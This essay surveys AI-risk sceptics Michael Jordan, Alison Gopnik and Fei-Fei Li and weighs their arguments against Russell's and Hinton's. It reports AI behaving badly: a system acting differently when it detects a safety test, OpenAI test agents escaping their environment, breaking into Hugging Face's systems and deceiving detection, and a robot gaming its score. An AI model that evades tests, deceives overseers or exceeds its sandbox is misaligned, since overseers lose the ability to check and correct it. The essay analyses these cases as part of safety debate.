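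Others were more critical. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, agreed in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"* (2019) that the field needed an engineering discipline whose systems "work as claimed", but she thought Jordan had left out an important lesson from history and a crucial part of the engineering problem. Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, wanted machines that model human frailty and correct for it. Jordan replied that this was intelligence augmentation under another name, and suggested calling it "stupidity mitigation". He also joked that researchers on the West Coast shared his views and those on the East Coast did not. The pattern fitted every reply he had read so far, and he offered it as an example of the false positives that current AI systems would pick up.

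Brendan McCord objected that it is very hard to imagine what researchers could use as a guide other than the brain. Jordan answered with a science fiction story in which Martian computer scientists look to Earth for something intelligent to copy. They find the brain impossibly complicated but notice that almost every restaurant in a city has the ingredients it needs, day after day. Nobody plans this. Farmers, drivers and cooks each know a small part of what is going on and make local decisions. Together they form a system that adapts to bad weather and has worked for thousands of years. A Martian might well call this market intelligent. Jordan added that he was not proposing to replace computer science with economics, and he called the scientific study of the brain one of humanity's grandest challenges.

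### From bridges to markets

Jordan was impatient with talk of superintelligence before he wrote the essay. In an October 2014 interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, the journalist Lee Gomes asked him about people who believe in the singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves until they leave human intelligence far behind. Jordan replied that "it's not an academic discipline" (Gomes, 2014). He thought it was partly philosophy and partly literature, and he had never seen it produce an idea for an algorithm. Jordan soon published a response to the interview, as Bob (2014) noted on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, where readers argued over whether the magazine had framed his views fairly. The remark about the singularity comes from his own answers, not from the magazine's introduction.

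Jordan's complaint was reasonable at the time, but it became weaker two years later, when Russell's group published its off-switch proof, the kind of technical work Jordan had found missing.

In 2014 he was more worried about data analysis. He told Gomes that if people build thousands of bridges without any science, many will fall down, and he thought people were building predictive systems the same way. With millions of facts about each person, an analyst can always find some combination that predicts heart attacks perfectly by chance. He predicted a "big-data winter" within two to five years, when investors would decide that big data had been a mistake. It never came, and investment in machine learning soared. That failed forecast is a reason for caution about his predictions for the industry, but his technical warning about false positives did not depend on it.

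By 2023 Jordan was also arguing against autonomy in AI. In slides for a signal-processing conference, he called it mostly a "look, Ma, no hands" aspiration and wrote that it should be "a secondary goal at best" because of its dangers (Jordan, 2023).

*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) states his alternative most fully. Jordan thinks it is just as valid to compare a large model to a culture as to a person, though people readily choose the person because the model produces fluent language. The model contains the opinions, phrases and stories of a vast number of people, and it can turn what they agree on into useful abstractions. He compares whole AI systems to markets in which people and machines trade services and data, and each participant knows things that the others do not.

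Jordan's best evidence that a model's makers cannot simply collect all this local knowledge comes from biology. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted about 200 million protein structures. Jordan and his colleagues used these predictions to test whether proteins with a certain kind of fluctuation in their structure were more likely to undergo phosphorylation, a chemical change that affects whether a protein is active. The predictions gave a very narrow range for the answer, but the true value lay well outside it. Jordan suspects that few such proteins were in the training data because they are hard to crystallise. AlphaFold is accurate overall, but scientists tend to ask about things that nobody has studied much, where it is least reliable.

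His group's remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small number of real measurements to correct a large number of predictions. If *f* is the model's prediction and *Y* is the measured truth, the estimate of an average is the average of *f* over the large set plus the average of *Y* − *f* over the small one. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of all proteins have some property. Biologists then measure 500 at random and find it in 24% of them, where the model had predicted 31%. The model was seven points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 23%. The error bars now depend mostly on the 500 measurements, so they are wider but reflect the real uncertainty. The method needs those 500 proteins to be typical of the rest, so an engineer still has to check where the data came from.

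Jordan admits that the discipline he wants hardly exists. Chemical and electrical engineers had basic equations to work from, and they learned to build large systems from parts they could test and repair separately. AI has nothing equivalent. "We are winging it," he writes in the 2025 paper. He means this as a call for better engineering, but it also limits how reassuring he can be, because it implies that nobody has a theory of what these systems will do that could rule out a catastrophe.

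### Pricing bad products out of the market

Statistical contract theory is a small working example of the engineering Jordan has in mind. A regulator wants to keep useless drugs off the market, but the companies that submit drugs know more about them than the regulator, and they make money from any drug that is approved.

Suppose a supplier pays 10 for each drug trial, and a worthless drug passes 5% of the time. If a drug that passes earns the supplier 500, a worthless one brings an expected profit of 0.05 × 500 − 10 = 15. A supplier with nothing good to sell therefore has an incentive to submit as many worthless drugs as it can. If it submits 1,000, it can expect to get 50 onto the market and make 15,000, even though the regulator has run every trial correctly at a conventional error rate.

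Suppose the regulator caps the prize at 200. The expected profit on a worthless product is then 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0, so a supplier gains nothing by submitting one. A good product that passes 80% of the time still earns an expected 150, so its supplier will submit it. The regulator has used the supplier's private knowledge without having to learn it. It could also leave the prize at 500 and make the trial strict enough that a worthless product passes only 2% of the time.

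The contract's exact counterpart in statistics is the e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most one when there is no real effect. With the cap, the prize is 20 times the price of the trial. A supplier receives the prize if the product passes and nothing if it fails, so a worthless product returns an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the stake, which satisfies the definition. With a prize of 500, the average is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is too high. Jordan and three colleagues proved that, in general, a contract of this kind removes the profit from bad products if and only if its options can be written as e-values.

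A regulator can also offer a choice of trials. Suppose a company can choose between the trial above and a stricter one, which also costs 10 but offers a prize of 1,000 and passes a worthless product only 1% of the time. A company with a worthless product expects to earn nothing from either. One with an excellent product, which has a 90% chance of passing the ordinary trial and a 70% chance of passing the strict one, expects to earn 170 from the first and 690 from the second. One with a mediocre product, with chances of 30% and 4%, expects 50 and 30. Each company's choice therefore reveals what it knows about its product.

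E-values have another advantage for products that need repeated checks. If a company tests a worthless product 20 times at the usual 5% level, the product has a 64% chance of passing at least once. With e-values, the company can multiply the results of successive tests, and a worthless product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a combined value of 20, however many tests the company runs. That would suit software that its makers keep changing after release.

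The contract controls the supplier's profit but doesn't limit the public's loss. A company that overrates its product will still submit it, and a bad product that is approved may do far more than 200 worth of damage. Regulators can usually withdraw a useless drug, but they would need a much lower error rate for a product whose first failure might be irreversible.

### The dispute with Hinton

In his *Libération* interview of October 2026, Jordan rejected Hinton's argument about superintelligence. Jordan told Cerf that Hinton believes researchers have worked out how the brain functions and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they liked and combine what the copies learn, so knowledge would grow exponentially and produce superintelligence. Jordan considers such science fiction harmless as an occasional topic but very harmful once it dominates public debate.

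His most detailed objection is to the claim that the brain learns by gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. On Machine Learning Street Talk in May, he said that Hinton's side took the success of large models as proof of this claim. Jordan doubts the claim and thinks most neuroscientists would too. He had told Gomes much the same in 2014. An artificial "neuron" is a weighted sum passed through a simple function, which statisticians were already using in the 1950s and called logistic regression. Real neurons are living cells that send spikes, and nobody knows how they store what a person has learned.

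Jordan may well be right about the brain, but Hinton's argument does not depend on AI working like the brain. Since 2023 Hinton has stressed how different digital intelligence is from it, because identical copies of a program can share what they learn directly, while people have to explain things to each other. Companies routinely run many copies of the same model at once, and they train models by spreading the work over many machines and combining the results.

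The step from pooled learning to superintelligence is much more doubtful, and Jordan's own work suggests why. A thousand copies of a program trained on the British ultrasound study would all misread the new scanner's images in the same way. Pooling their experience would not reveal the error unless one of them compared its diagnoses with the babies who were later born. This objection would not apply to copies that could gather fresh evidence, but they would be closer to the autonomous systems that Jordan considers dangerous.

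Some of Jordan's criticism of Hinton has no bearing on whether Hinton's argument is sound. He complained to Cerf that Hinton had never created a company that offers real services to real people. He was kinder to Yoshua Bengio, who gives similar warnings, because Bengio works directly on safety.

Jordan's deepest objection may be that talk of existential risk discourages young people, whether or not the risk is real. On Machine Learning Street Talk, while discussing the idea of fusing many artificial brains, he said, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." He was thinking of people in their twenties who want to build useful things but hear that the technology will either wipe out humanity or leave them nothing to do, which he finds "so demoralizing". That is a good reason to tell students about the many other problems they could work on, but a poor reason to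 ignore the question. If extinction were likely, people in their twenties would have more reason than most to want to know.

### When the product pursues a goal

Endorsers of the existential-risk view can accept nearly all of Jordan's engineering programme but reply that it has to cover systems that pursue goals. A bridge does not change how it behaves during an inspection in order to stay open, but software that plans ahead might, if passing helped it achieve its goal. Engineers would then need methods that still work when the system responds to being tested.

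Part of Jordan's answer is that engineers should not aim for autonomy. He blames the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 on bad engineering practice. When the podcast's host raised the risk of software that acts without direct supervision, he said that aeroplanes crash much less often than they did in his childhood, and credited autopilots. The comparison supports him on automation in general. But a pilot can take over from an autopilot, and the autopilot has no plan that a takeover would disrupt. Russell worries about machines for which this is no longer true. Advice against building autonomous systems also doesn't protect anyone from the companies that build them anyway.

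Jordan's own theory allows for machines with goals of their own. He describes markets in which some participants are not human, and warns that one agent may deliberately bias what it tells another to suit its own goals. The agent he has in mind may be a large model. His mathematics is about dealing with someone who knows more than you do and wants something different, which is close to the problem Russell's group studied in the off-switch game.

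In the contract example, the cap of 200 worked because the regulator knew that a bad product passes 5% of the time. Suppose instead that the product is an AI system that can tell when it is being tested, so a dangerous version passes 60% of the time. Its supplier would then expect a profit of 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110. To remove that profit, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 17, which would leave a good product that passes 80% of the time earning only about 3. The regulator would also first have to discover the 60% pass rate, using tests that the system might recognise.

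## Alison Gopnik: large models as cultural technologies, not agents

Gopnik calls a large model a cultural technology, like writing or a library. She objects to the existential-risk framing because, in her view, such a model doesn't pursue goals or even act as if it did. A product would have to do one or the other to behave better during a safety test than it does afterwards.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science*, is the fullest statement of this view. Gopnik wrote it with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. She had expressed the idea earlier, when GPT-3 was still a leading model. In *Imitation vs Innovation*, a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she called intelligence and agency "the wrong categories" for such systems.

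### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing to estimate which words are likely to come next. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter, the reply draws on phrases and conventions that thousands of earlier applicants worked out. Farrell and colleagues think the user is really dealing, through a machine, with those applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

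A library catalogue only helps people find texts, whereas a large model can also rework what it has absorbed, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. The article therefore compares models to markets and bureaucracies as well, since both condense information on a large scale. A baker who sees the price of flour go up will use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a war. The price summarises what many farmers and merchants know, but nobody could recover the details from it. The article argues that a model summarises its training text in the same useful but incomplete way. Jordan similarly compares a model to a culture.

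Shalizi (2025) calls the view "Gopnikism". He defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as writing, printing and sound recording did. He sees language models more as "a new form of information retrieval" than as minds. Farrell returned to the subject in an August 2025 essay, which New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) presents as a comparison of four versions of the idea. Farrell wrote that the perspective sets aside talk of the singularity. He also noted that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had started to play down AGI, though Altman's remarks are poor evidence of what AI can do.

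If Gopnik is right, Russell's argument fails because it assumes that the system is an agent. A library, however large, has no plans that anyone could disrupt. The *Science* article argues that scaling, the industry's word for adding data and computing power to existing designs, will not turn a large model into an agent.

The authors still think models can cause harm, and one of their worries is distortion. Developers train models to do well on average, which favours common cases over rare ones. Suppose 95% of the questions people ask are ordinary and 5% are unusual, and an old system gets 10% of each kind wrong. If a new system gets 5% of the ordinary questions wrong and 20% of the unusual ones, its overall error rate falls from 10% to 5.75%, which its developers can report as an improvement. But people with unusual questions are now twice as likely to get a wrong answer.

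Gopnik and her coauthors also worry about money and power. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers profit from paying less for the writing. A few companies own the largest models, so they may keep most of the gains from material that other people produced. Earlier technologies caused similar conflicts, and societies responded with libel law, peer review, deposit insurance and securities regulators. People had to fight for these institutions and keep revising them, as the coauthors point out, so legislators who accept Gopnik's view still have plenty to do.

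The comparison with bureaucracies is less comforting than the one with libraries. The article gives the example of central banks, which relied on a few economic indicators, paid little attention to housing, and so helped to bring on the 2008 financial crisis. Markets produce carbon emissions although no trader aims to warm the planet. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi add that such institutions have no intentions but are often indifferent to particular people and sometimes hostile to their interests. Nobody can switch off the world economy. A society could therefore lose control of a technology that has no goals. The remedy would be better institutions rather than Russell's deferential machines, but the loss of control could still be permanent.

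### Stone soup

Gopnik turned her thesis into a parable in the essay "Stone Soup AI" (2025). In the folk tale, hungry travellers tell villagers that they can make soup from stones, and the villagers add their own food until it really is soup. In her version, which the blogger lmorchard quotes in *Involuntary Stone Soup AI* (2025), technology executives say they have a magic algorithm that will produce AGI. They add that it will be even more intelligent with more data, so the users offer the texts and images they have stored on the internet. The *Science* article lists other ingredients, including ratings from tens of thousands of workers and the ingenuity of people who write prompts.

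The parable is a good account of who deserves the credit. Its flaw, which Lmorchard's title points to, is that the villagers chose to contribute and many writers and artists did not. This strengthens Gopnik's case about power but not her case against the takeover story, since knowing who contributed to a model doesn't tell us whether it is safe.

### How children find things out

Gopnik's view of AI grew out of her research on children. She distinguishes imitation, which passes on what people already know, from truth-seeking, in which a learner acts on the world, sees what happens and revises its beliefs. Culture depends on both, because someone has to discover a thing before others can copy it. Language-model training rewards predicting text that people would probably write, so a popular falsehood can be as good a prediction as the truth. The *Science* article attributes models' hallucinations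 (confident inventions) to this, and holds that models have no conception of truth and falsity.

Psychologists study truth-seeking with the blicket detector, a machine Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000 that lights up when somebody puts the right blocks on it. Experimenters call these blocks "blickets", a made-up word, so that no child knows in advance what one is. Under an "or" rule, any single blicket is enough, while under an "and" rule two must be on the machine together. The "and" rule is harder to establish, because if blocks A and B light the machine together, either one alone might have done it.

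In 2014 Gopnik and her colleagues found that preschool children were better than adults at recognising an "and" rule from evidence, because adults tended to assume an "or" rule. A Bayesian calculation shows how more experience can lead to a worse answer. If the evidence is four times as likely under an "and" rule as under an "or" rule, an adult who initially thinks "or" is nine times as likely as "and" will still favour "or" by nine to four. A child with no initial preference will favour "and" by four to one.

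A team that included Gopnik then let children run their own tests. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged four and five used an on-screen version of the machine at a science museum. On average, the children lit it in under 30 seconds but kept experimenting for several minutes. About two-thirds tried the same objects in a different order, and some checked whether the machine would light up with nothing on it.

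The children explored inventively but not very efficiently. An ideal experimenter who considered only the two rules would have needed about four tests. Of the children who had first watched demonstrations of both rules, 71% collected enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with only 32% of those who had watched an ambiguous demonstration. The team suspected that the children were testing possibilities the experimenters had left out, such as whether the order mattered. That habit is valuable in a scientist, but the study doesn't show that four-year-olds reliably solve the problem.

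### A teapot instead of a compass

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik compared how well people and language models find new uses for everyday objects. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes the design. A typical problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot would work. In a separate imitation task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass.

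GPT-4 scored 83.3% on the imitation task, almost matching people's 84.9%. On the innovation task, adults scored 95.7%, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. Yiu and her co-authors concluded that learning from text might not be enough for this kind of innovation.

Gjerde and colleagues found a weakness in this interpretation. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody concluded that children struggle to innovate. The scores are also dated, since they come from 2023 models.

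The three psychologists wrote 20 new problems, made them harder by adding a fourth object, and gave them to 100 adults and to newer models. When GPT-4o had to name its choice at once, it scored about 12 points below people. When the prompt told it to assess each object first, it scored 85%, less than a point below people. With that prompt, it chose a wig to replace a broom every time, whereas GPT-3.5 never did. Both models did very badly on a problem that 80% of people got right, in which the answer was to cut up a cucumber with a ruler. People may have done better because they have handled rulers and cucumbers.

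In one version of a second experiment, which tested 296 adults, there were nine objects to choose from. People scored 79% on that version and GPT-4o scored 71%, so a gap remained. Neither experiment included children, so they do not exactly repeat Gopnik's comparison. But much of the gap that Yiu and her co-authors attributed to learning from text may have come from making the model answer without reasoning first.

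### Models at the blicket machine

Early language models were poor at the blicket task even when people did the experimenting for them. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, including Gopnik, described the tests and results in words to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. GPT-3 named every real blicket but also up to seven objects that were not. PaLM did better, and got the "and" machines completely right when given roughly the same description as the children.

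The same paper contains Gopnik's most direct evidence about systems trained by trial and error. Her team let small reinforcement-learning agents practise on simulated machines for up to three million steps. The agents learned those machines but did badly when the test used rules that the researchers had left out of the practice. The team cautioned that the agents had only a handful of rules to learn from. The agents also started with no knowledge from human culture, unlike agents built from large models today.

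*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Gopnik, reported very different results. The study used four objects and a new word, "nexiom", to make it harder to rely on the published blicket studies. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, there are 32 possible explanations. Each test shows only whether the machine lights up, so even a perfect experimenter may need five tests. The team let 102 adults, half with each rule, choose their own tests, and gave six language models 24 attempts at each rule. An answer counted as correct only if it identified both the rule and the exact set of nexioms.

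| Who ran the tests | Correct under the "and" rule | Correct under the "or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

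GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally scored below the "top human" level under the "and" rule. But they define top humans as participants with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. The study did not test children, who might have done better than the adults.

The study does support Gopnik's theory of how people learn. Another 102 adults watched a replay of somebody else's tests, so they saw the same evidence but hadn't chosen it. Under the "and" rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the tests. People apparently learn more from an experiment when they are checking their own ideas.

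*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard "and" and "or" machines every time. The researchers then built a machine that secretly switched from an "and" rule to an "or" rule after three successes. Without special software, the model gave the right answer in 96 of 110 attempts. In 12 of the 14 failures, it stopped before it had seen any evidence of the change. The model did worse when the right blocks worked only 70% of the time, because it had to distinguish a wrong guess from bad luck.

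Gopnik could reply that the models learned how to experiment from human writing, and she would probably be right. But they couldn't have learned from it which two of four objects would light up a machine that somebody had just set up at random, so that discovery was new. It was also very small, and Alderete and colleagues had told the model about both rules in advance. These studies show that the best models can now choose among known kinds of explanation by experiment, but not that they can invent a new kind, which is closer to what Gopnik admires in children.

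### An agent made from culture

None of these experiments directly measures danger. A four-year-old is a better scientist than GPT-3 was and doesn't threaten humanity, while someone who is bad at science can still be good at burglary. Russell's argument depends on whether a system pursues goals, which the origin of its knowledge doesn't settle. A general who learned everything he knows about war from books, which are cultural technologies, is still an agent. A schoolteacher passes on culture and also makes plans. So something can be both a cultural technology and an agent, and the *Science* article leaves some room for this when it denies that large models are "primarily" agents.

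Developers can use a large model to build a system that is an agent in the sense Russell's argument requires. First, they train the model by trial and error on tasks whose results they can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. This training reinforces whatever sequence of steps led to success, including steps that no person ever wrote down. Then they connect the model to tools through software that runs its output as a command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times.

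The nexiom experiment is a harmless example of a model temporarily acting as an agent. The researchers gave GPT-5 a goal and let it choose which objects to put on the machine. It used what it saw to choose the next test, and it ran about ten tests in its successful attempts under the "and" rule. Most of what it knew still came from human text. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 also chose actions in pursuit of a goal, with much more at stake.

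Gopnik and her co-authors have a more demanding idea of an agent. They write in the *Science* article that intelligent agents act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and then "design novel goals". A coding agent falls short if a person always supplies the goal. Russell's coffee-fetching machine also falls short, because it only pursues the goal it was given. A system can therefore fail Gopnik's test for agency and still meet every condition in Russell's argument.

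The two Berkeley professors disagree mainly on this point. If a machine has to come up with its own goals before it can be dangerous, Gopnik's research on how children do this is relevant, and today's systems may be a long way from doing the same. If it only has to pursue someone else's goal competently, the library comparison applies to a bare language model but not to the products that companies build from one. The article's claim about scaling can be correct in either case, because developers who make agents also change the training and add tools.

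### What Gopnik and her co-authors say in reply

Gopnik compares the takeover scenario to the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control. In remarks published by the John Templeton Foundation, she calls this "a very ancient story reflecting a very ancient anxiety" and says it does not capture "what the current systems are doing". The story's age is not evidence against it, since people also told ancient stories about floods, which are real. Her claim about current systems is the one that matters, and it needs new evidence whenever the systems change.

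The *Science* article concedes that artificial systems could in principle have human-like abilities to find the truth, since human brains have them. In early 2025, Gopnik and her co-authors considered all existing attempts very far from that point, and they treated how to handle future agents as a separate debate. They also noted that even models that reason at length usually start from a conversation with a person. But that person may not watch the hundreds of steps that follow.

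In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi still called it a "category error" to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

In a lecture at Berkeley in November 2025, Gopnik said that a machine with human-like intelligence would have to develop over time and have people or other intelligent agents to care for it (UC Berkeley News, 2026). This follows naturally from her work on childhood, and it may be right about human intelligence. But a machine could be dangerous without that kind of intelligence, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without developing as a child does.

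Gopnik does not appear to have directly addressed large models that developers have trained to pursue goals and connected to tools. To still compare such a system to a library, she would have to explain why the steps it chooses do not count as actions, or why the people around it will always be able to stop them.

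## Fei-Fei Li and Stanford's human-centered AI institute: present harms first

Li, like Gopnik, thinks AI has no aims of its own, but she mainly argues that the harms it already causes through bias, disinformation and disrupted work are more urgent than possible human extinction. She also helped build a large institution around these priorities, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

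### From a driveway to an institute

In the summer of 2016, Li talked in her driveway with Stanford's provost, John Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician who was buying the house next door. Etchemendy had encouraged humanists to use technology, and Li told him that technologists now needed the humanities. Nearly everyone building AI came from mathematics, computer science or engineering. She wanted more philosophers, historians and behavioural scientists to influence it, and more women. Their account of the conversation, in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), does not mention extinction.

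They announced the project in October 2018, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018). The harms they named were job insecurity, convincing fakes and biased algorithms. HAI opened on 18 March 2019 with three principles that match its initials:

- **Human impact:** researchers should study and forecast how AI affects people, and guide its development accordingly.
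- **Augmentation:** AI should extend what people can do, not replace them.
- **Intelligence:** researchers should develop machine intelligence as subtle and nuanced as the human kind.

The last principle fits poorly with the idea that extinction is a distant concern. It describes what Jordan would call human-imitative AI, and Russell's argument starts from the possibility that somebody succeeds in building it. The first principle gives HAI a good reason to ask what would happen then, so its founding documents allow for research on extinction even though they don't mention it.

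In the 2018 announcement, Li and Etchemendy also contrasted AI with nuclear energy and biotechnology, because people all over the world could develop AI at fairly low cost. "We can't control something so diffuse," they wrote, though they thought people could guide it. They meant that no one could control who builds AI, which is a different problem from a machine resisting correction. But the first problem makes the second worse, because stopping one laboratory from using a dangerous design would not stop the others.

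### How an institute sets priorities

A university institute can influence what a field studies without rejecting any topic, because researchers tend to work on what gets funded. HAI had funded about 50 projects by the time it opened. Its examples included algorithmic bias, intensive care, personalised learning and refugee placement. One project aimed to make machine learning more robust and easier to interpret, which overlaps with technical safety research, but none of the examples was about losing control of AI.

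Stanford HAI reported that by May 2026 it had awarded $60 million in grants and had a network of more than 400 scholars. The grants total over ten times the $5.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre at its founding. In November, seven teams won a total of $3.5 million for work in medicine, science, law and education.

HAI also publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics that journalists and officials can quote. Its findings in November 2026 covered public opinion, the labour market and AI investment, which had passed $1 trillion. A statistical report tends to cover things that happen often enough to count. That excludes human extinction, but a report can still count warning signs, such as AI systems escaping from tests.

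The institute reaches legislators through its Congressional Boot Camp, which it first planned with Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for the summer of 2019. Attendees who know little about AI are likely to learn there which problems experts take seriously. A programme for corporate affiliates gives companies regular contact with the institute. Li and Etchemendy had hoped that Stanford would both learn from Silicon Valley and advise it.

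HAI's director, James Landay, says that human-centered design has to consider the user, the community and society at the same time. Stanford University (2026) says the enlarged institute's mission is to advance humanity through discovery, innovation, education and "societal impact". Preventing extinction could easily fit that mission, but a researcher reading it would not guess that this was a priority.

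### What Li has said about extinction

Li published a memoir in November 2023, six months after the one-sentence extinction statement, and interviewers asked her about the warnings. "I'm more concerned about the risks that are here and now," she said in an interview that HAI publicised as *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* reports that she respected Hinton's fears and thought people should discuss them, but saw other "catastrophic risks to society" as "more pressing and urgent". Her examples were misinformation, disruption to work, bias and invasions of privacy.

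In a December radio interview, Science Friday's *An AI Leader's Human-Centered Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the host, Ira Flatow, suggested that Li did not believe AI posed an existential threat. Li asked to be "more nuanced". She called the future of intelligent machines a worthy topic for scholars, like the Roman Empire or bacteria, but said that "as of now" the social risks were more urgent. She thought public discussion was unbalanced and that, as HAI's co-director, she had a responsibility to talk about the risks it neglected.

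Her language was much stronger by 2024. She told a Bloomberg conference that she worried about "the overhyping of human extinction risk", which was "blown out of control", according to Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*. She said there was nothing wrong with thinking about extinction, but that it "belongs to the world of sci-fi".

In August 2026, on stage with Hinton and Ng in Las Vegas, Li asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate. She said that fear helps neither people trying to learn nor policymakers trying to be rational, Buntz reported. She partly blamed her own profession for public fear, telling Bloomberg that month, "We've done a bad job communicating with the public," according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI*. A Pew survey had found half of Americans more worried than excited about AI in daily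 life. By then Li was both a professor and the head of an AI company, and she has since agreed to join AMD.

She attributed the fear only partly to ignorance. 网易智能's *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg interview, reports her view that AI gives people dignity and control when it helps them do something new, and takes both away when it replaces them at work. This explains well why people worry about their jobs, but it has little bearing on Hinton's fear of extinction. Better communication would calm that fear only if the danger were small.

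### Are the harms here and now?

Li argues that AI is already hurting people, while extinction is speculative. In her view, AI is a tool, so its dangers come from the people who make and use it. Because money and attention are limited, she thinks they should go first to the harms people are suffering now, and that governments should pay for independent research that companies have little reason to do.

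There is good evidence of present harm in education, which Li discussed at length in Las Vegas. Buntz describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than a control group, but scored 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Students who used a version that gave hints designed by teachers solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well as the control group on the exam.

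This strongly supports HAI's second principle, because changing the design removed the harm. But the students who got hints learned no more than those who had no AI.

Job loss is a weaker example of a present harm. In a Gallup survey from early 2026, only 1% of unemployed people who had been laid off said they lost their jobs because of AI or automation, compared with 15% who cited restructuring, though some may not have known the real reason. But 18% of employed adults thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their jobs within five years.

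Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at HAI, said he had never seen "such a gap" between a technology's capabilities and its actual use. If companies close that gap, many more people could lose work. But mass unemployment caused by AI is still a forecast, as extinction is. Li could still put unemployment first because it seems more likely and because governments have experience helping unemployed people. Those reasons require comparing the probabilities of the two risks and the remedies for them, which the phrase "here and now" does not do.

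### "Not my priority" and "not real"

In 2023 Li said that extinction was not the most urgent risk, and in 2024 she went further, suggesting that it was hardly a real one.

The difference matters when dividing a budget. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to split between present harms and preventing extinction, and that each doubling of the money spent on a problem does a fixed amount of good, three times as large for present harms. If the foundation spends *x* million on present harms, the total good is proportional to 3 ln *x* + ln(100 − *x*), which is greatest when *x* is 75. Present harms come first, but preventing extinction still gets $25 million. It should get nothing only if the work would do no good, either because the risk is not real or because nobody knows how to reduce it.

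Li's 2023 position fits a division like this one. Her "sci-fi" remark would justify spending little or nothing only if she could show that the risk is tiny. Ng tried to show this by estimating it at one in 10 million. Li gave Bloomberg no estimate, so her argument depends largely on her claim that AI is a tool.

### Does a tool have aims?

Li stated this claim most fully in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a spring 2024 interview with Frueh. Tools "don't have independent values", she said, so developers and governments must take responsibility for them. She said that nobody talks about the future of electricity or steam, only about the future of the people who use them. When she feels discouraged about AI, she said, it is because of people's irresponsibility and distortions and the influence of money and power.

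This is right and useful as a claim about responsibility. A bank whose software unfairly refuses loans shouldn't be able to blame the software. But people can be responsible for things they don't fully control. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite even though the dog chose to bite, so the claim doesn't rule out losing control of AI.

To reassure anyone about extinction, Li needs the stronger claim that AI will act on its makers' values. Russell's vacuum cleaner is a counterexample. Its designer valued a clean floor, but the machine dumped dirt and collected it again because that earned a higher score.

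Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes a much more serious case, discussed at an HAI panel on 22 September 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing had reached outside their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of them had worked together over an extended period. They appeared to know that people might detect them, and they took steps to deceive. People had set the task, but the agents found their own way to do it. Even if the agents are called tools, the break-in was still a failure of control.

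A tool can escape control even if it has no goals. Li told Flatow that people had also been afraid of fire when it was new, and fire regularly gets out of control when people think they are using it safely.

Li gave another reason for confidence in an interview that 凤凰网 published in October 2026, saying she had seen no clear evidence that any machine-learning model has human-like awareness. She said that models learn patterns from data and that mathematics can explain what they do. She may well be right, but Russell's argument does not require awareness. A chess program can still capture its opponent's queen even though mathematics can explain its every move.

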